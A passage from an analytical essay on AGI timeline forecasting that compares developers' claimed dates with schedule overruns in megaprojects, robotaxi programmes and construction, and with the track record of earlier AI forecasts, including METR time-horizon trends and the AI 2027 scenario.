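A British chemical company made the bomb estimate for a plant in Britain, before the American Manhattan Project took over the work. Seven partners, including the European Union, China and the United States, are building ITER, an experimental reactor in France. Its managers postponed its first operation to 2025 and then, in 2024, to 2034. If they meet that date, the ratio will be 2.8.

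The Human Genome Project finished early partly because a private company, Celera, announced in 1998 that it would sequence the genome first. The public project then moved its own target forward to 2003. The sequence it completed that year still had gaps amounting to about 8 percent of the genome, which other scientists did not fill until 2022. Measured to 2022, the work took 2.1 times as long as promised, so whether the project finished early or late depends on the standard for "complete".

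A median of five hand-picked cases is very weak evidence. Here the median is 1.65, but it would be 0.95 without cancer and ITER, and at least 2.0 without Apollo and the genome. Cancer could reasonably be excluded, because its target date came from campaigners in a newspaper advertisement and cancer is many diseases. But if we find a good reason to drop each failure, only successes will remain.

Fame also distorts the sample. People remember programmes that triumphed or became a joke, as fusion has, and forget the many that governments quietly closed. A fairer class would contain every project that one agency funded in a given year, with its outcome. Davidson's 11 successes have the same weakness. Suppose scientists had also pursued 11 equally ambitious goals, each for longer than the slowest success took, without reaching any of them. The median time for all 22 would then be at least as long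 as the slowest success took, instead of 75 years.

The programmes also ran late for different reasons. ITER's delays came largely from faulty components and the difficulty of coordinating so many partners, so it belongs with construction projects. A better example of delay in fusion research itself is a prediction from 1955, when the Indian physicist Homi Bhabha, presiding over a United Nations conference on atomic energy, said that a way to control the release of fusion energy would be found within two decades. In December 2022 an American laboratory first got more energy from a fusion reaction than its lasers had delivered to the fuel. If that counts as what Bhabha predicted, the ratio is 3.4. Lack of money was part of the reason for the delay. In 1980 Congress set a goal of a demonstration plant by about 2000, but later did not provide the budget for it.

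Apollo and the genome project were enormous undertakings, but when they began, rockets could already reach space and biologists could already sequence DNA. Fusion scientists and cancer researchers still had to discover how to do what they had promised. AGI belongs in the first group if more computing power and steady refinement of existing methods are enough, and in the second if it requires a discovery nobody has made. Sarma and colleagues list this question among the main causes of disagreement about AGI timelines. Answering it requires looking at the details of current AI research, so the choice between two outside views depends on an inside view.

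### Self-driving cars

Self-driving cars resemble AGI more closely than megaprojects do. The companies developing them publicly announced target dates, depended on investors who preferred early dates, and were training software to do something that people do without much thought.

| Who and when | Promise | Outcome | Schedule ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sergey Brin, Google, September 2012 | Ordinary people can use them within five years | Driverless rides open to the public in Phoenix, October 2020 | 1.6 |
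| Ford, August 2016 | Driverless cars for ride services in 2021 | Its partner Argo AI closed in October 2022 | Abandoned |
| General Motors, November 2017 | Robotaxis at scale in big cities in 2019 | Small paid service in June 2022, funding ended in December 2024 | 2.2 for the small service |
| Elon Musk, Tesla, April 2019 | More than a million robotaxis in 2020 | Small service in Austin from June 2025 | At least 4.0 by January 2026 |

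Google's project, which became Waymo, is the one clear success. By February 2026 it was giving more than 400,000 paid rides a week, or about 57,000 a day, in six American metropolitan areas. But in 2018 Waymo and Jaguar had announced plans for up to 20,000 cars within two years of the start of production, enough for a potential million trips a day. A forecaster would get a ratio of 1.6 for the first public service, which was an early deployment, and a much larger ratio for use wide enough to change society.

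A forecaster who looked only at companies still working on robotaxis would also underestimate the delays. Ford gave up, and General Motors stopped funding its robotaxis after one of them dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco and California suspended its permits. The forecaster has to record these cases separately, as failures.

How much to adjust an AGI timeline claim depends on whether it is about one company or the whole field. In 2016, Ford promised driverless cars without steering wheels by 2021. It missed that date, but 2021 would have been roughly right as a forecast for the industry, because Waymo was already carrying passengers without a driver in 2020, although its cars kept their steering wheels. When several companies are trying to build the same thing, a claim about the field comes true as soon as one of them succeeds, so adjusting it by the average company's delay is too pessimistic.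 A claim that AGI will exist by 2028 therefore deserves a smaller adjustment than a claim that a particular laboratory will have built it by then.

The causes of delay in driverless cars apply only partly to AGI. Companies could not remove the driver until the car could handle nearly every rare situation, such as a police officer directing traffic by hand. An AI company can sell an assistant that is right most of the time and leave users to catch its mistakes, so it can earn money while it improves the product. But a system that does most economically valuable work at or above human level would need much of the reliability that took car companies so long to achieve. Getting road permits and buying thousands of vehicles also caused delays, but mostly in spreading the service after the technology worked, and software has no close equivalent to either.

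Four promises are also far too few for a reference class, and they are not independent. The companies were all working on the same problem with similar methods in the same decade, so if one underestimated it, the others probably did too. We could learn more about the companies' executives from a hundred more of their promises, but we would still have evidence about only one technology.

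## Where the comparison with construction fails

Project managers often say, usually wrongly, that their project is too unusual to compare with others. *The Uniqueness Trap*, by Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues, describes a manager at a logistics company who rated a warehouse software installation in the Czech Republic as absolutely unique because it was the first in that country. The company had already installed the same package in nearly 1,000 other locations. Flyvbjerg calls this *uniqueness bias*, the tendency of planners and managers to see their projects as more unusual than they are. An AI developer who dismisses the record of railways and IT systems may be making the same mistake.

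The warning rests mainly on a study of IT projects. For *Uniqueness Bias* (2024), Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues asked the managers of 219 finished projects to rate, from one to ten, how far they agreed that their project was unique and therefore difficult to compare with others. Each extra point was associated with a cost overrun about five percentage points higher. Using a fitted curve, the researchers estimated that a project rated ten had a 37 percent risk of going at least 76 percent over budget, compared with 1 percent for a project rated one. They then looked for precedents for the 59 projects rated seven or higher, and for every one they found a similar earlier project in the same organisation or industry.

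The evidence is much weaker for dates. The researchers found no correlation between perceived uniqueness and delay among the 108 projects with schedule records (p = 0.524), although a sample that small could easily miss a modest one. The managers also rated their projects after they had finished, so some may have called a project unique *because* it had gone badly. Flyvbjerg and colleagues accept in the 2024 paper that they can't rule this out statistically, but in *The Uniqueness Trap* they call the bias "the cause of the overruns".

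Some differences between projects are real, as the gap in overruns between solar farms and nuclear waste stores shows. Flyvbjerg and colleagues tested the hypothesis that IT projects have the same cost risk as other projects, and rejected it. A difference should count only if it changes what causes delay and its effect is visible in data. Being the first project of its kind in the Czech Republic meets neither condition. The fat tail of IT cost overruns is visible in data, and vague goals and an invisible product are plausible causes.

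AGI development differs from construction in at least six ways that deserve this test. Below, "earlier" means earlier than the date a forecaster would get by adding a typical construction delay to a developer's claimed date.

### No agreed design

When an owner decides to build a railway, engineers already know roughly what the work will involve. AI developers have methods that keep producing better models, but nobody has a specification for a system that would be AGI. A contractor who underestimates known work finishes late by some proportion of the plan, but a laboratory that lacks an essential idea could be delayed for almost any length of time.

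Suppose there is a 70 percent chance that existing methods are enough and the work takes three years. Otherwise, AGI needs a discovery that has a 5 percent chance of arriving in any year. AGI is more likely than not within three years, but there is an 18 percent chance that it hasn't arrived after ten, and a forecaster who wants 90 percent certainty has to allow 22 years. The missing design hardly changes the median forecast, but it makes a long delay much more likely.

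The data partly support this. Hong Kong's road projects overran their first schedule estimates by much more than the estimates made just before tender, when the designs were further along. But in the IT study, having many unknowns in the design did not help explain extreme cost overruns once the researchers controlled for how unique managers thought the project was. Managers were more likely to call a project unique when its design had many unknowns, so the uniqueness rating may partly measure those unknowns.

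A developer could reply that AI has improved for years without a blueprint, mostly through larger and better-trained versions of systems that already worked. Someone who believes this might raise the 70 percent to 95, which would lower the chance of still waiting after ten years from 18 percent to 3. Most of the disagreement about the tail is over the first of these probabilities.

### No fixed completion point

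AGI has no clear completion point like the opening of a bridge to traffic, and even a written threshold can leave room for argument. Anthropic's safety policy contains a threshold for "dramatic acceleration" of AI research. In November 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compared the policy with METR's findings about the company. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes her conclusion, which was only that it looked as if Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

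The date for AGI can move earlier or later because a company can lower its standard for AGI and critics can raise theirs. It can also be unclear when a construction project is finished, but a railway's owner can't finish it by changing the definition of a railway. Forecasters who write down the definition of AGI and the test for it in advance remove most of this difference, so they shouldn't adjust the date for it again.

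### Several teams, and the first one counts

A construction forecast usually covers a single project, such as one tunnel. A claim about when AGI or driverless cars will arrive covers a whole field, and is settled when the first company succeeds. If each of five independent teams has a 50 percent chance of succeeding by a given date, the chance that all five fail is 0.5⁵, or about 3 percent, so the chance that at least one succeeds is about 97 percent. The field reaches even odds much sooner, when each team has only a 13 percent chance.

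The teams' chances are not independent, though, because they train similar kinds of models and compete for much the same chips, so one obstacle could stop them all. Suppose there is a 40 percent chance of an obstacle that no team can overcome in time, and that without it each team independently has a five in six chance of succeeding. Each team's overall chance is still 50 percent, but the chance that at least one succeeds falls from 97 percent to 60 percent. If the teams always succeeded or failed together, that chance would be 50 percent, and the extra four teams would add nothing.

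There is some evidence that the companies don't all know the same things. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) records that Anthropic removed information from the published version because it thought the information could speed up other developers. Anthropic would have had little to hide if every laboratory had the same methods. Competition therefore makes AGI arrive somewhat earlier in the field, though by far less than the 97 percent figure suggests.

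The earliest of five competing companies' dates probably comes from the most optimistic forecaster, just as the lowest of three honest bids for a bridge is probably too low. Anyone who starts from that date needs a larger correction for optimism, which could cancel the benefit of having five teams.

### Short cycles

In the database that Flyvbjerg and colleagues use, the average time from investment decision to completion ranges from one year to 14, depending on the type of project. AI developers release new models far more often. Cotra noted in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 only two and a half months after Opus 4.5. A team that gets results every few months can abandon a bad idea before spending years on it, whereas a dam builder may discover bad ground only after spending most of the money.

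Repetition lowers costs in some industries. In the 1930s the engineer Theodore Wright observed that each time total aircraft production doubled, the labour needed to build one more aircraft fell by 20 percent. The cost of solar panels has fallen at a similar rate. But nuclear power stations have generally become more expensive as more have been built, and Flyvbjerg and colleagues attribute this to the stations' one-off designs.

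AI models probably fall somewhere between the two. Each release gives a company practice in making the next model but not in making AGI, and a company could release every model on time without ever reaching AGI. Short release cycles expose mistakes sooner, which should make the date somewhat earlier, but nobody has measured by how much, so they justify only a small adjustment.

### AI that does part of the research

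AI models now do a large part of the work of developing their successors, whereas a tunnelling machine doesn't design a better tunnelling machine. According to figures published by Anthropic, its AI model Claude wrote more than 90 percent of the code the company added in September 2026, and each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024 ("Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September", Infobae, October 2026).

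Research involves much more than writing code. Anthropic estimated in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, explains the method. Anthropic listed about 15,000 tasks from a sample of July's internal records, chat messages and other documents, and sorted them into 542 categories at different levels of detail. Claude investigated how staff did each kind of task. A separate Claude model then graded how much of it AI did, on a scale from no involvement to full autonomy.

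In this scheme, AI leads a task if it does most of the work from a high-level instruction while people only supervise. Claude did none of the measured work with full autonomy, but it at least collaborated on more than 90 percent. Anthropic used its own product to grade Claude's work, so outsiders should treat the 26 percent as a rough estimate. If Anthropic graded both months in the same way, the rise since February is more informative than the level.

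Neither figure measures speed. One researcher at METR (2026) suggested that AI code may be wordier than human code, and that much of it may be code nobody would have bothered to write before, worth perhaps 5 to 20 percent as much as normal code. Measuring speed directly has also become difficult. METR (2026) discounted the results of one of its experiments because many software developers refused to take part if they had to do some of the work without AI. Their absence probably made AI look less useful than it is.

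METR has since compared two AI models in *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026). Researchers randomly assigned people to a newer Claude model, Fable 5, or to Opus 4.6, and gave them eight hours to make a training program run faster. The people with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. This was a pilot with a single task, and the results were unusually easy to measure because anyone can time a program.

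The best evidence about research as a whole comes from METR's study of Anthropic. According to Mowshowitz's summary, METR concluded that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI was probably responsible for most of the acceleration. Work that took four years at the old pace would take two at double speed, or between 1.3 and 3.1 years across METR's range. METR's evaluators saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, but readers can't check this because Anthropic redacted the bottleneck analysis, along with most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR adds that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

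Bottlenecks are the main reason for doubt. When AI speeds up only part of a job, the rest limits the gain, a principle that engineers call Amdahl's law:

overall speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p ÷ s)

Here p is the share of the total time that the faster part used to take, and s is how many times faster that part has become. If coding took 60 percent of a project's time and AI makes it 20 times faster, the whole project becomes 1 ÷ (0.4 + 0.03), or about 2.3, times as fast. Even if coding took no time, the project would be only 2.5 times as fast. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes this problem at Anthropic, where people can't review code as fast as Claude writes it.

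Computing power is another limit, since faster staff still have to wait for experiments to run. Estimates of its importance vary widely. The METR researcher guessed that overall progress would double when researchers became about 3.5 times as productive. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* gives a guess of about five times, and Anthropic's estimate implied about 40. If METR is right that progress has already roughly doubled, mostly because of AI, the lower figures look much more realistic than Anthropic's.

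Judgement may be the hardest part of AI research to automate. METR asked models to design new tests for AI systems, and its staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). A laboratory whose models can write any program but can't choose a promising research direction still depends on a limited number of people.

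On balance, this difference passes the test, and it makes the expected date earlier. But a developer's date may already assume that AI will speed up its work. Anthropic told investors that AI which improves AI is central to its plans, so its forecasts presumably include that speed-up. Moving such a date even earlier would count the speed-up twice. If a bottleneck then limited the speed-up, the developer would be late for a reason that doesn't arise in railway construction.

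### Progress on a measured trend

Outsiders can test each new AI model, which lets a forecaster extend a trend instead of relying on a developer's promise. The best-known trend is METR's *time horizon*, the length of task that a model completes half the time. Length here means how long a skilled person would need, not how long the model takes. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, the evaluators first estimate the human time for each task. They then run the model on the tasks and fit a logistic curve, which in this case has the form

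chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^β)

where t is the human time for the task, h is the model's time horizon, and β describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half.

The horizon was about an hour in March 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported that public models had reached horizons of up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers, and that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, they would reach 167 hours (about a month of full-time work) in September 2027 and 2,000 hours (about a year) in autumn 2028. If doubling slowed to once every seven months, close to the average pace from 2019 to 2025, they would reach 2,000 hours in the middle of 2030. The data don't show which of these horizons, if any, corresponds to AGI.

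A sceptic can fairly object that a rising benchmark trend doesn't show that a working product has been delivered. The horizon is the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, which is a low standard for most jobs. If β were 1, a model with a 27-hour horizon would succeed 80 percent of the time on tasks of nearly seven hours, but 99 percent of the time only on tasks of about 16 minutes. Car companies had vehicles that drove well most of the time years before they could remove the driver.

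The measurements are also noisy at long horizons. METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, with a 95 percent interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval was wide because METR had few tasks long enough to test the model properly. Its upper bound is more than 12 times its lower bound, which is equivalent to about 13 months of progress if horizons double every 3.6 months. METR has since added longer tasks, but the estimates also depend on which tasks it chooses. When METR (2026) revised its collection in January, it acknowledged that it had no rigid rule for selecting tasks and that the change slightly altered what it was measuring.

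Most of the tasks involve software, where a computer can check the answer. Developers can train models on such tasks automatically, so models may improve faster on them than on other tasks. Epoch AI found that AI progress had accelerated on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, and warned that progress on harder-to-check work may not have accelerated in the same way. *When AI Builds AI*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, goes further and concludes that existing evidence, including benchmarks, is insufficient for forecasting how far AI research will be automated.

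A measured trend doesn't cause AGI to arrive sooner or later, so strictly it fails half of the test. It is still useful for checking a developer's date, because it doesn't depend on the developer's optimism. The current trend is evidence against a long delay, at least for software work. How much weight that evidence deserves depends on how accurate earlier extrapolations have been.

### What survives

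None of these differences makes people better at forecasting their own work, and correcting for optimism doesn't require an earlier project of the same kind. Nobody had landed people on the Moon before Apollo. When NASA's engineers estimated its cost at $10 billion, the agency's leaders objected that the figure assumed everything would work. The engineers raised it to $13 billion, and the leaders then asked Congress for $20 billion. Flyvbjerg considers that increase the most important reason Apollo came in on budget.

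Construction delays are harder to defend as a *minimum* for AGI. In 2004 a Swedish official asked Flyvbjerg how much it might cost to dismantle the country's nuclear power stations. Flyvbjerg had no data on such work, so the official suggested using the overruns of roads and railways as a floor, since dismantling reactors would surely be riskier. The approach became national policy. The official's reasoning worked because the obvious differences all made dismantling reactors riskier. The lack of a design for AGI suggests a longer delay than in construction, but rival teams and AI's own contribution to research suggest a shorter one.

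The construction record is therefore most useful for judging a company's claim about its own system, since another team's success wouldn't fulfil that claim. A typical schedule overrun of 20% to 40% is a reasonable first guess at how optimistic the company's date is. The record is a worse guide to when the first AGI will appear anywhere, and it probably understates the risk of a very long wait.

Flyvbjerg and colleagues advise managers who can't find a comparable project to break their project into parts and look for precedents for each part. Nobody has built AGI, but developers need data centres and power supplies. These are ordinary construction, so the megaproject record applies to them directly.

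## How AI forecasts have turned out

Earlier AI forecasts are the closest reference class for a predicted AGI date. No predicted AGI date has come true on terms most people accept, but people have also predicted smaller steps, such as test scores and solutions to famous problems, and many of those deadlines have passed. The founders of the field expected far too much progress, while most people who made forecasts after about 2022 expected too little.

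### The founders' dates

In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two of the first AI researchers, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, 39 years after the prediction, for a schedule ratio of 3.9. In 1965 Simon predicted that machines would be able to do any work a person can do within 20 years. The ratio for that prediction has passed 3 and is still growing. Marvin Minsky wrote in 1967 that the problem of artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a persistent critic of AI companies' claims, opens his satirical *A very very brief history of AI so far* with Minsky's line and jokes that the early hubris was at least good for raising money.

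Lists of failed forecasts like these are easy to make and can be careless. The website Boys Who Cried AI lists the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge's 1993 prediction of superhuman intelligence within 30 years as closed and incorrect. But Vinge also wrote in the same essay that he would be surprised if it came after 2030, and that date has not passed.

In 2012 Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala analyzed 95 dated predictions of human-level AI. More than a third gave a date 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made. Experts chose dates in that range about as often as amateurs did, and predictions that had already failed looked much like those whose dates had not yet passed.

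The collection consisted of whatever public statements people had found, so it probably left out many cautious forecasts. The researchers also often had to turn a vague sentence into a single year. Most of the predictions fell outside the 15-to-25-year band. If people always predict AGI in twenty years, they will be wrong until twenty years before it arrives, and then they will be right. The pattern therefore suggests that the old forecasts contained little information, but it doesn't show that the next forecast's date will be too early.

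### Forecasts scored since 2022

Forecasts are better evidence when people give probabilities in advance on questions with clear answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers a contest held between June and October 2022, in which 169 superforecasters and subject experts made predictions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. The institute rewarded accurate predictions. By mid-2025 it could score 38 of the 172 questions.

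Three of the AI questions concerned scores on the MATH, MMLU and QuALITY tests, which cover competition mathematics, general knowledge and reading. The fourth was when AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which it did in July 2025. Superforecasters gave that outcome a 2.3 percent chance and experts gave it 8.6 percent. Across the four questions, superforecasters gave what happened an average probability of 9.7 percent and experts gave it 24.6 percent, according to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. Better language models raised all of the scores, so the four errors are closer to one big error than to four separate ones.

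The same forecasters were too optimistic about green technology. Superforecasters expected machines to remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and experts expected 0.60 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram, compared with forecasts of $4.50 and $3.50. Both technologies depend on building industrial plants. Two examples don't prove much, but they fit the idea that the record of past construction projects is a better guide to industrial plants than to AI models.

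Individual forecasters also failed to beat two mechanical rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. The institute points out that many questions concerned rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly, which makes both rules look better. The median forecast was considerably more accurate than individual forecasts, but it still did not beat the rule that extended the trend.

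A more optimistic group did better on AI. Around the start of 2025, the AI Digest, an online publication, collected forecasts for the end of that year from 421 people, most of whom had found the survey through social media or the AI Digest's newsletter. Half expected machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares their median forecasts with the results.

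| Test | Best score when the survey opened | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; 1 is a human expert's level) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software problems) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

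SWE-bench was the benchmark on which the forecasters clearly overestimated progress. OpenAI's o3 model had raised the best score to 71.7 percent while the survey was still open. The forecasters expected a further gain of about 16 points, but the score rose by nine. They reasoned, sensibly, that coding suits models trained to reason, that companies compete for high scores on this test, and that scores on other tests had often risen quickly to near the maximum. Epoch AI agreed with all of this and could not explain why the result fell short. The forecasters also overestimated public alarm. They expected 2 percent of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, and about 0.6 percent did.

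People who expected human-level machines before 2030 predicted the next year's AI test results about as well as people who expected such machines later. A good record on these short-term forecasts is therefore no guide to whose AGI date to trust.

### The mathematics surprise

The largest known error concerns mathematics. In a December 2024 survey, AI Impacts received responses from 1,580 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences (*Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*). Todd reports that their median date for AI solving a major open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054. The Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for each of these seven problems in 2000. AI seems to have solved one of them in September 2026, 21 months after the survey, although formal validation could take several years. The researchers had expected it to take about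 29 years, so the schedule ratio is 0.06 if the result holds. By October, AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

A panel with more time to think also underestimated how fast AI would progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) questions the same people repeatedly. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) gives answers from August and September 2025 by 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public. The experts included computer scientists, economists, people in industry and staff of policy institutes. The experts' median forecast was a 10 percent chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem, or substantially help to solve one, by 2027, rising to 20 percent by 2030 and 60 percent by 2040.

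Events with a 10 percent chance happen one time in ten, so this result alone doesn't show that the panel was badly calibrated. But the panel also underestimated AI progress on other questions. Todd, who joined the panel, forecast that the best FrontierMath score would be 32 percent at the end of 2026 and 97 percent in 2030, which was higher than most of the other answers. The score was already about 40 percent at the end of 2025 and reached 94 percent by September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming, Todd forecast 23 percent for the end of 2026, again well above the average, but models scored 53 percent at the end of 2025. Most panellists also expected AI to assist with 4 percent of work tasks by the end of 2025, and the actual share was 5.7 percent.

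Todd explains that AI had been improving faster since 2024, but nobody could tell in early 2025 whether that would last. Many of Todd's forecasts therefore fell halfway between the older trend and the newer one, and they were too slow because the newer trend continued. Kahneman and Tversky recommend a similar approach, since their formula moves an estimate toward the average of past cases. Here that made the forecasts worse, because the past cases came from a slower period.

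The other mistake was to measure progress in percentage points. Low test scores tend to grow by multiplication, so a rise from 2 to 4 percent is comparable to one from 10 to 20 percent. Someone who thinks of the first as a gain of two points will expect a score of 10 percent to rise only to 12.

But benchmarks are an imperfect measure of useful ability. Sarma and colleagues note that models often reach the top of leading tests within two years of release, and that test questions have leaked into training data. Either could make progress look faster than it is. This objection applies much less to the mathematics results, because those problems were unsolved and had no answers to leak.

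Forecasts of AI's effects on society did better. Todd agreed with most forecasters that AI would have no large effect on employment or economic output by 2026, and it has had none. Bringing forward a forecast of transformative AI because of the mathematics surprise would mean using evidence about AI's capabilities to correct a forecast about its effects on society.

AI researchers' forecasts have sometimes matched the pace of progress. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly*, written soon after the release of ChatGPT, compares events with a 2016 survey in which 352 researchers predicted when AI would reach 32 milestones. It concludes that the experts were, overall, "just right" rather than too slow or too fast. The underestimates of recent years may therefore reflect an acceleration in progress that forecasters can't assume will continue.

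### What company leaders promised

The heads of AI companies made much bolder forecasts than the panels. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that the vast majority of the panel's forecasts predicted far less progress than those leaders' claims of imminent superintelligence. The deadlines for three of the leaders' claims have passed, and the AI Forecast Ledger lists all three as missed.

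| Who and when | Claim | Schedule ratio by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk, April 2024 | AI smarter than any one human around the end of 2025 | At least 1.5 |
| Sam Altman, January 2025 | The first AI agents may join the workforce in 2025 | Depends on the test |
| Dario Amodei, March 2025 | AI writes 90 percent of code within three to six months | At most 3 at Anthropic, counting from six months |

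Musk made the boldest forecast. Marcus's *$10 million says we won't see human-superior AGI* quotes Musk's guess that AI would "probably" be smarter than any one human by about the end of the following year. Marcus offered to bet against it, and an investor proposed raising the stake to $10 million. Late in 2024, Musk still expected such a system by the end of 2025, according to Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees*. The ratio of 1.5 assumes that no AI has yet met the description. People will disagree about when one does, because "smarter than any one human" is vague and models can already solve mathematical problems that nobody had solved, yet still fail at things most people can do.

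The accuracy of Amodei's claim depends on whose code he meant, which he didn't say. If he meant all the code in the world, his date was plainly wrong. At Anthropic, the company's figures put Claude's share above 90 percent in September 2026, 18 months after he spoke. The share may have reached 90 percent earlier, so the ratio of actual to predicted time for Anthropic is at most 3 against the six-month deadline, or 6 against the three-month one.

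Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote only that agents *may* join the workforce in 2025 and materially change what companies produce. The Ledger counted this as a miss, although a claim about what may happen can hardly be wrong. *AI 2027* made a similar prediction, that coding agents would function more like employees in 2025, and Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) judged it fairly accurate in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. They were grading their own work, but they also had evidence, since Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, was already earning money at a rate of more than $500 million a year by September 2025.

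### Two ways to grade the same promises

In October 2026 Todd judged that company leaders had been only a little too optimistic, because what they promised within six months took six to 18 months. Marcus has been much harsher about Musk, accusing him of "a track record of overoptimistic predictions about AI" (Mind Matters' *AI analyst Gary Marcus calls out Elon Musk on AI hokum*).

The two graders disagree less about the facts than they seem to. If a leader promises something in six months and it arrives in 18, that fits Todd's rule but counts as a miss on a strict scorecard. Amodei's claim about code is an example if it is read as a claim about Anthropic. The graders disagree mostly about whether a year's delay matters, and it may not matter much to someone deciding when to prepare for AGI.

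They also draw on different claims. The Ledger logs what it calls the "loudest" predictions. These are mostly of dramatic things happening soon, so the list will contain many forecasts that were too early and few that were too late. A superforecaster who gave AI a 2.3 percent chance of winning the Olympiad medal made a large error, but that error would not appear on a scorecard of AI hype. The Ledger's one correct forecast, Eliezer Yudkowsky's bet that AI would win the medal by 2025, was also a bet on fast progress.

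Todd's sample has the opposite weakness, because it covers 18 months in which AI improved unusually fast. Leaders who always promise rapid progress will look good in such a period even if they know nothing. In July 2025, Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, forecast that AI would make great advances in mathematics. Marcus called this "pure fantasy", but Schmidt was one of the few people who got it right. Critics who rightly doubt Musk's dates can therefore still badly misjudge the pace of progress.

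Even a famous miss can be hard to score. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years and that people should stop training them. The Ledger records a miss because the number of American radiologists rose by 17.3 percent between 2014 and 2023. That increase shows Hinton's advice was bad, but it is weak evidence of whether software could read scans better than a radiologist by 2021. A good scorecard would grade the forecast and the advice separately. According to Lee, the *State of AI Report* grades a prediction with several conditions on all of them, not just the easiest.

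Todd's rule is risky to apply to longer promises. A six-month promise that took 18 months took three times as long as promised and was also 12 months late, and these two ways of measuring the same delay lead to different corrections. For a system promised in two years, multiplying by three gives six years, while adding 12 months gives three years. The leaders' settled claims can't show which correction is right, because nearly all of them had short deadlines.

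The AI leaders' longer-range predictions are still unresolved. At Davos in January 2025, Amodei predicted AI "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things" by 2026 or 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gave Anthropic's related forecast of powerful AI by early 2027 only about a 6 percent chance and called it unfortunate that the company had not also predicted intermediate steps that outsiders could check. So far, the leaders' short-range promises have mostly come true later than they said, while the events the panels forecast have mostly happened earlier than predicted.

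### The AI 2027 scenario

In April 2025, the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a detailed story in which companies automate coding at the start of 2027 and reach superintelligence by the end of that year. The story includes many numbers and dates, so the authors could later measure how closely actual progress matched its pace.

In February 2026 Lifland and Kokotajlo gave each of the scenario's measurable predictions for 2025 a *pace*. A pace of 1 means that events were on schedule, and 0.5 means that they were moving half as fast. Their overall figure was about 0.65. If the pace stays constant, the schedule ratio is its inverse:

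schedule ratio = 1 ÷ pace = 1 ÷ 0.65 ≈ 1.54

The scenario has coding automated about 21 months after its publication. At 0.65 times the scenario's pace, that step would take 32 months and arrive in late 2027. Superintelligence, which the scenario places 32 months after publication, would arrive in mid-2029. The authors then allowed for slower growth in computing power and staff, which pushed the whole sequence to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

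The overall pace averages over large differences between measures. The scenario predicted that the best SWE-bench score would rise from 72 to 85 percent by mid-2025, but it reached 74.5 percent, less than a fifth of the expected gain. OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead of schedule. Its valuation reached $500 billion in October 2025 instead of June, and because the scenario had allowed only about two months for that rise, it took roughly three times as long as predicted. Progress on longer coding tasks was either on schedule (1.04 times the predicted pace) or well behind (0.66 times), depending on whether the comparison uses the curve implied by the scenario's underlying model or the one published by mistake.

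The estimated pace also depended on how the authors combined the predictions. Averaging by category gave a pace between 0.58 and 0.66, while treating every prediction separately gave a mean of 0.75 and a median of 0.84. They gave reasons for preferring the category figures, but the range shows how uncertain the 0.65 estimate was from the beginning. In July 2026, with more data, they raised it to about 0.75. In August, Lifland and colleagues put it at 0.7 to 0.9. At those speeds, the scenario's automation of coding would fall between March and October 2027.

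The authors' own forecasts moved much further. The table gives the year by which each author saw an even chance of AI that is at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. This is a higher bar than most definitions of AGI.

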